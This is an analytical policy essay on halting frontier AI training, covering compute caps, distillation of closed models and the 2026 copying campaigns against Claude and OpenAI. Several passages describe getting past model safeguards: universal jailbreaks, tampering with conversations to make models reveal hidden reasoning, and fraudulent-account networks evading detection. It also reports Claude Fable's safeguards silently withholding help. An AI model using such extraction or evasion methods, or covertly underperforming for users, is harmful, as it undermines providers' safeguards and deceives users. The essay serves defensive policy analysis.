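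Closed models aren't secure either. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of forbidden request. But developers can make these attacks much harder. For biological misuse, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get around the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. Someone with a copy doesn't face this obstacle, so the copy may be more dangerous than the original even if it's somewhat less capable.

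Removing dangerous material from the training data is a safeguard that could survive copying, because the model may never learn the dangerous skill and then can't pass it on to a student model. AISI reports early evidence that this can work while leaving useful abilities intact, but it's unclear how precise the method is. It also has to be done before training, so it can't make existing models safer.

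### Why the date of the halt matters

In November 2025, MIRI judged that existing models weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close to some dangerous capabilities and stressed how hard it is to tell. MIRI is mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control. Scher and colleagues treat large cyberattacks and new biological weapons as possible catastrophes that humanity can probably survive, while superintelligence could cause extinction. A model could therefore be acceptable under the draft and still help someone kill a great many people.

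At the time of that judgement, no model had completed The Last Ones. A halt then would have left the world with models that couldn't reliably take over even a small, weakly defended network on their own, whereas a halt in December 2026 would leave it with models that break into a better-defended network every time.

Abilities of this kind can appear abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. If the halt had come between those two models, defenders would have had one fewer serious ability to defend against while the treaty lasted. The thresholds apply only to new training, so a small delay in signing could matter more than a large difference in the thresholds.

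A halt doesn't completely fix what existing models can do. People can improve a model's performance by building better scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks refining the scaffold around a leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The better scaffold also needed only 13 percent as many tokens to reach a given level of performance. This took no further training, so a limit on training computation wouldn't prevent it. A government judging whether the capabilities that exist at the halt are tolerable should leave some margin for abilities that nobody has yet brought out.

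### Time for defenders to adapt

The main reply to the objection is that a halt gives defenders time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the developers with the most compute will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and that others will get it later as training becomes cheaper. The leading developers can therefore discover the danger, warn governments and help build defences while few people have access.

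In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that attempts to keep a capability from spreading will eventually fail because it gets cheaper to reproduce. She calls the interval before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. AISI similarly argues that safeguards on the most capable models can't prevent all misuse, but they delay the point at which a harmful ability becomes cheap and widely available.

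While development continues, defenders have little time to prepare for a new AI capability before attackers get it. In cybersecurity, they have roughly four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Suppose defenders need a year to prepare for each advance and attackers get it after five months. Defenders will be seven months late for every advance as long as the frontier keeps moving. After a halt, they catch up seven months after the last advance has spread, and have no further advances to prepare for.

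For abilities that exist only in closed models, the buffer before others have them could be much longer than five months, because a halt would also stop large open-weight developers. A hidden group with a few chips might need years to match the frontier. A halt therefore helps defenders by slowing the spread of the last advances before it and by preventing new ones, but it does not restore the buffer for abilities that people can already download.

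This reply assumes that a defence exists and that people can put it in place. Both are more plausible for software than for biology.

#### Software

Defenders of software have some advantages. Once a company has written a patch, copying it to another computer costs almost nothing. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers, and get them first if developers give them early access. GPT-6.2 Astra found ways into Zero Energy that its designers hadn't put there. The owner of a real network could run a similar test, fix what the model found, and run it again. A successful attack takes around $50 of computation, so many companies could afford to repeat this often.

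But a patch protects only the people who install it. Some hospitals and factories run old equipment whose makers no longer provide updates, and small firms may have nobody to install them. An attacker needs only one way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Patching known flaws also isn't always enough, since Kimi K3.1 Pro got around the defences of patched machines in some of its runs.

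The weaknesses in cryptography show how long adaptation can take even when a replacement already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum standards, but have now brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Many organisations with less money and expertise will presumably take longer. The move also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses turn out to affect the encryption used on them.

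Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument against one company or country stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also stops most adversaries from building better models. Even under such a treaty, a hidden group could still search for flaws with a model it already had.

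A long halt would probably favour defenders of software, because the amount of important code is finite and decades would be enough to repair or replace much of it. The dangerous period would be the first few years, when copies of capable models might spread faster than the repairs.

#### Biology

People cannot be protected against a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. The fastest vaccine development so far, for COVID-19, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first emergency approval of a fully tested vaccine. Manufacturers then needed much longer to produce enough for the world. An attacker could also choose among many pathogens, and a vaccine for one may be useless against the others.

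Other defences work against many pathogens at once. Governments could stockpile good masks and improve the ventilation of public buildings. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen every order for dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker no matter how good a model's advice was. A halt would make these measures more worthwhile, because attackers would be less likely to get a better model that could help them evade the screening. But each measure takes years and a lot of money, and screening works poorly if a few suppliers refuse to take part.

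MIRI argues, in response to plans that rely on adaptation, that some technologies favour attackers. If attacking always takes far fewer resources than defending, more time may reduce the damage without ever making the technology safe to spread. Biology could be such a case, since one person might release a pathogen, while defenders would have to keep billions of people from inhaling it. Scher and colleagues mention helping defenders early as one proposed response to AI risk, but they consider preventing superintelligence the only acceptable one.

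That answer supports a halt, since a halt keeps attackers from getting better tools. It also weakens the case for tolerating copies of the tools that exist. Negotiators could reasonably accept that most cyberattack abilities will eventually spread, provided the treaty delays the most dangerous ones while defenders fix vulnerabilities. But a model that can give substantial help with a pandemic weapon may never become safe for everyone to have. A treaty would have to keep that model from being copied for as long as defences were inadequate, which might be as long as the treaty lasts.

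## How much training compute a distilled model needs and how a cap counts it

Negotiators who want to stop people from copying a dangerous model can't rely on a compute cap, because copying takes too little computation. At six operations per parameter per token, training a language model takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model takes about $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating text requires only the prediction step, so generating $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ FLOP. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, $N$ counts only the active parameters.

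DeepSeek fine-tuned its student models on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens. For the student with 32 billion parameters, that comes to 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table compares this with larger runs on a model of the same size, using the chip speed MIRI assumes.

| Run on a model with 32 billion parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Status under MIRI's draft |
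|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on DeepSeek's scale | 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 13 hours | Below every threshold |
| Distillation on a much larger set | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 2 weeks | Needs a report and approval |
| Pretraining, short | 5 trillion | 9.6 × 10²³ | 1.9 years | Needs approval, just under the ban |
| Pretraining, more typical | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 years | Banned |

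The 100 billion tokens are Epoch's rough figure for what MiniMax may have collected from Claude.

These times are too short because they assume that the chips run at peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts the speed of real training runs at 20 to 60 percent of the chips' peak, usually in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent, the 13 hours would become about 34. The longer time wouldn't change the run's legal status, which depends on the number of operations. Even if the group went through DeepSeek's examples three times, it would use less than a quarter of the computation that triggers a report.

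The cap mainly limits the pretraining of new base models and hardly restricts distilling a teacher into a base that already exists. Five trillion tokens is a short pretraining run by current standards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion. A developer who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens would use more than three times the compute the cap allows.

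### The stock of existing base models

The 13 hours are possible only because someone else has already pretrained the base. Erben and colleagues think that whatever a developer adds later depends on enough pretraining. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning on synthetic data (text written by a model) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent. The fine-tuning took about 2 percent as much computation as the model's original training, which a group can skip by downloading a pretrained base.

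Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. More open-weight models have followed, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. How good a group's student model can be depends heavily on the best base model the group can download and fit on its chips.

Without open models to start from, a group working in secret would have to pretrain its own small base model. On 16 H100s, it could pretrain a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens in about five months, or one with 1.5 billion in about a month. The seven small language models on the European Commission's list have up to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so all of them would fall below the ban's threshold. But the group would have to hide a run of weeks or months instead of hours,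 and its student model would have the weaknesses of small models, especially in factual knowledge. The cap would therefore be a serious obstacle to copying. Because open models are already in circulation, most of that obstacle is gone, and a treaty can't restore it.

### The separate limit on post-training

MIRI's draft limits further training of models that predate the halt to 10²³ FLOP. This allows a model with 32 billion parameters to train on about 520 billion tokens, which is 130 times the size of DeepSeek's distillation dataset and more than the highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude.

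The limit has much more effect on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's training computation on post-training. R1's total was roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by that estimate post-training used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit. The rule would therefore have forbidden DeepSeek to produce R1's reasoning, but would allow a developer to copy that reasoning into a smaller model. This is roughly what Scher and colleagues intend. The limit helps keep large models from improving beyond the frontier, but does little about copies that stay below it.

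A fixed limit is stricter for larger models, because each token takes more computation. Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters could train on only about 41 billion tokens before reaching the limit. The European Commission wanted to treat models of all sizes equally, so it chose a relative rule. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A treaty could not use that rule, because for a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third is more than 160 times MIRI's cap on entirely new models.

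The draft sets its limits for a single training run and gives no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model a hundred times with slightly less than 10²² FLOP each time, and reach nearly 10²⁴ in total without reporting anything. Larger runs need inspectors' approval, but inspectors wouldn't know about these smaller ones.

### What lower thresholds would cost

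The reporting threshold would have to fall more than thirteenfold to cover the training of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model. Training the smallest of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5 billion parameters, would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or ten hours on a single H100. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

The European Commission raised its proposed threshold for a "general-purpose" model to 10²³ FLOP after noticing that its examples below that level were research models from academic groups and nonprofits. MIRI set its reporting threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. It also warns that a cap set too low would deprive the world of a great deal of value, and notes that large runs are easier to detect than small ones.

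A lower reporting line would mostly burden people who obey it. A hidden group doesn't file reports, so the line would affect it only if inspectors found it anyway, when prosecutors would have a clearer offence to charge. A lower post-training limit seems a better trade-off. At 10²² FLOP, developers could still train a 32-billion-parameter model on 52 billion tokens, probably far more than most companies need to adapt a model to their own work. The limit would prevent lawful developers from distilling on MiniMax's scale, though not on DeepSeek's.

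Lowering the 16-chip limit would slow distillation but not necessarily prevent it. The 13-hour run takes 27 hours on eight H100s and nine days on one. A single H100 has too little memory to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, but the group could adjust only a small part of the model or choose a smaller student. It might also get around any limit on cluster size by spreading a run across many small sites.

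A limit of one chip would apply to small businesses and perhaps some private individuals. If research continued and the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one within two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They give this as a reason to restrict research instead.

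The draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but after thirty days the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

### What different counting rules would include

All the figures so far count only the student's own fine-tuning. A lawyer might reasonably ask why the computation behind the teacher's answers, or behind the teacher itself, doesn't count too. Using DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student again, and assuming that its base trained on 18 trillion tokens, the totals are:

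| What the rule counts | Running total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Also generating the teacher's answers | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Also generating nine discarded answers for each one kept | 3.7 × 10²¹ |
| Also pretraining the student's base | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Also training the teacher | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

Counting the compute used to train the base model or the teacher would multiply this student's total by a thousand or more, moving it from below the reporting threshold to well above the ban threshold. It makes little difference here whether a rule also counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

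#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidelines on how to count training compute aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A developer must count the computation that went into any existing weights it starts from, so the student's base counts in full. It must also count the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The computation used to train a parent model for distillation doesn't count. The computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count either, because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

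DeepSeek's student would total about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under these rules, well below the EU's threshold. Distillation would account for only about 0.03 percent of that, so the EU's total mainly measures the compute used to pretrain the base model. It would be about the same whether the teacher was excellent or mediocre.

Erben and colleagues had recommended counting less. They would leave out the computation behind synthetic text, since a developer can store the text and reuse it for other models, and auditors can't easily tell which model wrote it. If the teacher supplies its output probabilities during the student's training, they would count the computation needed to run the teacher but not to train it. They also point out that a customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't measure the computation behind its answers.

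#### New York and California

New York came closest to regulating distillation directly with the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models that its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill published by the New York State Senate defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

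That last condition would have exempted nearly all distillation. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025. At that rate, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student cost less than $1,000 to fine-tune, and a run on 100 billion tokens would cost about $19,000. Even including the base model's pretraining, the total would be about $3.5 million. R1 was also too small to count as a frontier model, so the clause would not have covered its students however much their training cost.

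The clause never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed amendments with the legislature. She signed them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They align the act with SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds for models. The heaviest duties now fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

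The New York State Senate's amended text follows California's definition of a frontier model. Unlike MIRI's draft, this definition adds the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. But a student trained on a teacher's answers isn't a modified version of that teacher, so the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student, and neither state would treat a small model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model.

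These laws determine which companies must publish safety plans or undergo closer examination, so missing a few student models may be tolerable. A treaty that bans everything above its compute cap and allows everything below it needs stricter definitions.

### What a treaty would have to define

The first requirement is a running total of training compute for each model. It should include every later round of training and the compute used to train any weights that a developer merges into the model. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component when a developer merges several existing models, but admit that this could let developers hide computation. Adding up the components, as the EU does, is safer for a ban. Models from before the halt would still need a separate allowance, as in MIRI's draft, because many are already over the cap.

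The total should also include the compute used to generate training data, including answers that are later discarded. This adds little in DeepSeek's case, but if generation weren't counted, a developer could shift much of its work from training to generation. A developer that kept only one in a hundred of R1's answers would need about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the reporting threshold, to produce 4 billion usable tokens. If a developer buys answers from another company, the seller could report the compute used to generate them. The EU's exemption for public data would have to be limited to data published before the halt. Otherwise, developers could avoid the count by publishing the data they generate.

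A cap also needs a rule for low-precision arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that networks with 1-bit weights might count for 1/38 as much as ordinary ones, because their operations take so few resources. That discount would make a limit of 10²⁴ far looser. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would be a mistake, because it would ban every student of a model above the cap, however little the student had learned from it. Developers also couldn't comply reliably, since ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text written by models. A treaty could instead require approval for any deliberate training on the outputs of specified highly capable models, regardless of how much compute it uses. This would keep New York's original idea but drop the $5 million floor.

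Inspectors could enforce such a rule for runs above 10²² FLOP without many new powers, because MIRI's draft already gives them access to the training data and limits these runs to approved methods, including methods of generating data. Below that threshold, the rule would restrain companies and universities that care about the law but would do very little to stop hidden groups.

### Capability gains outside pretraining

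Caputo (2025) raised a broader objection to counting training compute at all. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that most rules for frontier AI assume capability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. At the time, leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest runs and were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo warned that if capability increasingly came from other sources, a threshold like the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP would miss it, and more companies would be able to reach the frontier.

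Developers have continued to scale up training since then, so the worry that pretraining had reached its limits looks premature. But methods outside pretraining can improve a model with very little compute. Erben and colleagues describe one step in the post-training of Tülu 405B, an open model from Ai2, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind the original model, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Counted on its own, a run of that size would fall below any practical threshold.

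Erben and colleagues reply that a cumulative count includes post-training, that regulators can review the threshold twice a year, and that the EU can designate a model below the threshold as risky because of its capabilities. They see the threshold as a way to select the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and suggest raising it to 10²⁶ for that purpose. This is a good defence of the EU's law, which has a second way to catch what the threshold misses, but a weaker defence of a treaty cap unless the treaty also has a way to act on dangerous models below the cap.

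MIRI acknowledges the uncertainty about post-training and inference, and proposes combining the cap with restrictions on research so that a given amount of computation produces roughly the same capability from year to year. These restrictions would help against methods that nobody has invented yet. But distillation and reinforcement learning already exist, and a cap would make them more attractive because thresholds encourage developers to favour whatever uses the least computation.

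These low-compute methods still need a strong base model. A cap prohibits pretraining a larger one, which limits how far the methods can improve capabilities, though nobody knows where that limit is. The cap offers much less protection against a group that only wants to match an existing model. Such a group needs a suitable base model, a good teacher model and a few chips, and the chips are the easiest of the three to get unnoticed.

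## Restricting access to the most capable models

A group that wants to copy a frontier model can download a base model and hide a few chips, but it still needs a teacher model whose outputs it can train on. The best models run only on servers their developers control, so a handful of companies decide who may use them and how. Those decisions largely determine how capable copies can be, because a group that can't query the best closed model has to distill a weaker one.

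How much these restrictions weaken distilled models depends on the open-weight models that anyone can download, because developers can still distill those. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and that gap can matter. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated network that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to break into. A group that could learn only from Kimi would have to develop that ability some other way.

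A student's capabilities also depend partly on how many of a given teacher's outputs its makers can obtain, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body. In the scaling formula of Busbridge and colleagues, the amount of data affects the gap between student and teacher through the term $B D_S^{-\beta'}$. Cutting the data by a factor of 100 multiplies this term by $100^{\beta'}$, or about four if the exponent is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. A student with 99 percent less data therefore learns less, but still much more than 1 percent of what it otherwise would.

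### What access means in practice

Most businesses reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers for a fee per token. The fee is a small obstacle to distillation. DeepSeek used roughly 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its small models. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost $100,000.

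Companies that a developer refuses to serve can go through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for instance, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that resell access through many fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

A distiller may not need an account. Anyone who runs a chatbot or coding tool on top of Claude can log users' requests and Claude's answers and sell the logs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some labs bought such transcripts from resellers and some silently passed their own customers' requests on to Claude.

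Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers usually hide it and show customers a summary. To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the other scored 71.8 percent, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

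### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mostly wanted to copy its skill at coding, using tools and working as an agent. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hiding Claude's reasoning does little to prevent this, since the grade is the useful part.

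Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

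The table converts these counts into tokens, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and compares them with DeepSeek's 4 billion. The two Alibaba periods overlap.

| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of DeepSeek's 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 9–21 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 | 33–81 |
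| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 288–720 | 72–180 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 | 380–940 |

The assumption may be too generous, and many exchanges are probably useless for training. But even at 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be nearly 40 times the size of DeepSeek's set. DeepSeek's own campaign was far smaller than the others, but it was still almost large enough to repeat the R1 distillation, and a hidden group would work at about that scale.

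Other developers have reported similar activity. Just Security notes that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and got models to reproduce their hidden reasoning. The operators didn't break any encryption or get into a database.

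NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), released on 8 September, officially accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running these campaigns and says the Chinese government probably knew. The three US agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share what they learn with each other. A bill on the subject has passed a congressional committee, and the president has issued an executive order.

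### Disputes over what the campaigns achieved

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. Lambert and Millidge think distillation helps the leading Chinese labs much less than the agencies suggest.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' timelines. The agencies list GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, about half a year before either of them. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updated versions. They also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and AISI was already testing Kimi K3 in July, so any such data could probably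 have contributed to only the last stages of training.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", citing network addresses, account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and confirmation from other companies. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. They also can't tell from the number of exchanges how many a lab trained on, or how good its model would have been without them.

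Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba didn't respond to requests for comment. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

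### Checking customers and spotting campaigns

A provider can verify customers' identities before selling them access. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers abused most often. No one has published a figure for how much such checks reduce copying. Customers can avoid them by buying through a reseller, because the provider checks the reseller and not its customers.

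Providers also look for unusual patterns of use. A single distillation prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill do not. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Per-account limits would miss a great deal of distillation. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, and many ordinary users send more. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that providers should therefore judge related requests in batches. This is hard to do in real time when requests come from many accounts and places,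 and they think providers mostly recognise campaigns only afterwards.

Automatic detection also produces false alarms. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. If one request in 10,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches all of them, ten million requests would produce 1,000 correct flags and up to 10,000 false alarms. As few as one flag in eleven would then be correct. A provider can reasonably block a flagged request, but it needs more evidence before it closes an account.

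### Hiding the reasoning

Protecting hidden reasoning has produced the strongest measured results. In multi-turn conversations, Anthropic sends the customer Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers had found that tampering with the conversation could make Claude reveal the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks the earlier conversation and, if it has changed, returns an error or leaves the reasoning out. The check covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For four slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

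In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that the company's new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this refers to reasoning tokens. The figure excludes ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

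OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that when the company had testers try to extract the hidden reasoning from earlier prompts, their success rate fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra (summarised in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). If each success yielded the reasoning for one problem, a group that wanted 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used, would have needed about 1.5 million attempts at the old rate. At the new rate it would need 400 million, which would be very hard to hide. But the rate applies to the methods OpenAI tried, and a new method that works reliably could undo much of the gain.

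It is also unclear how much a student loses when it learns from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that the loss can disappear after reinforcement learning. Students that had learned from what providers openly show then did about as well in mathematics as students that had learned from the full reasoning. OpenAI also gave its students light reinforcement learning, on coding and defensive security work, but those that had learned from the exact reasoning stayed ahead.

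These results may differ because of the subject, the amount of further training or the size of the models. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to do this training only for students with up to 3 billion parameters. A hidden group with few chips couldn't do much reinforcement learning either, so OpenAI's result is more relevant to it. A large lab could make up the loss more easily.

These restrictions also burden honest customers. Developers who shorten long conversations to save money have to rewrite their software, and Anthropic charges for requests that its safeguards block, even when the block is a mistake. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because that is often where the first sign of a problem appears.

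### Making answers less useful for training

A provider can also alter a model's outputs so that student models learn less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested one well-known method, antidistillation sampling, at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning those taught at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the highest strength did lasting damage to the students. No company could sell a teacher model weakened that much, and even a 10 percent loss would probably be too much.

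This is why the US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers. Distillers check the quality of the answers they collect, so the changes have to be hard to notice. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. But the harder the changes are to notice, the worse they are for customers whom a provider suspects by mistake, because those customers get bad answers without knowing it.

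Anthropic has already tried secrecy of this kind, building safeguards into Claude Fable that silently withheld some help with developing frontier models. After complaints, it apologised in June 2026 and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Simon Willison quotes. When Anthropic suspects distillation, it instead passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. That seems a better approach for a treaty to copy, because training on a weaker model's outputs directly limits how capable the distilled model can become, and customers whom Anthropic flags by mistake can complain.

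Refusing requests in the most dangerous fields can also prevent distillation. Javaheri and colleagues mention a campaign in which a rival tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills and failed, reportedly because the model's safeguards blocked the questions. Most customers lose little from such refusals, since few of them need help with attacks.

### What a treaty would have to require

Companies have weak reasons to do all this voluntarily. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. It also warns that distillers will move to less protected models if other providers don't do the same. A halt could make this worse, because companies that can no longer compete by training better models would compete harder on price and be tempted by a large customer that asks only for privacy.

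A treaty that aimed to limit copying would have to set the same conditions in every member state for the continued use of models trained before the halt. Providers of the most capable closed models would verify their customers, hide the models' full reasoning by default, and report suspected copying campaigns to a shared body. Cloud platforms and resellers would have the same duties, and a reseller that couldn't identify its customers would lose access. The list of covered models would hardly change from year to year, because nobody could lawfully train a better one.

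#### Limits on bulk use

Limits on volume need more care under a halt than they do now. If a group needs $D$ tokens and can collect $r$ tokens a day, it needs

$$t = \frac{D}{r}$$

days. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign would have passed 800,000 exchanges in about six and a half hours. A 99 percent reduction would stretch that to 27 days. In a race, a delay of this kind is worth something, because the teacher is getting older and a better one will soon replace it, as MiniMax's quick switch illustrates. After a halt, the teacher stays the best there is. A patient group could collect 800,000 answers in two years at about 1,100 a day, which is no more than a small software company might use.

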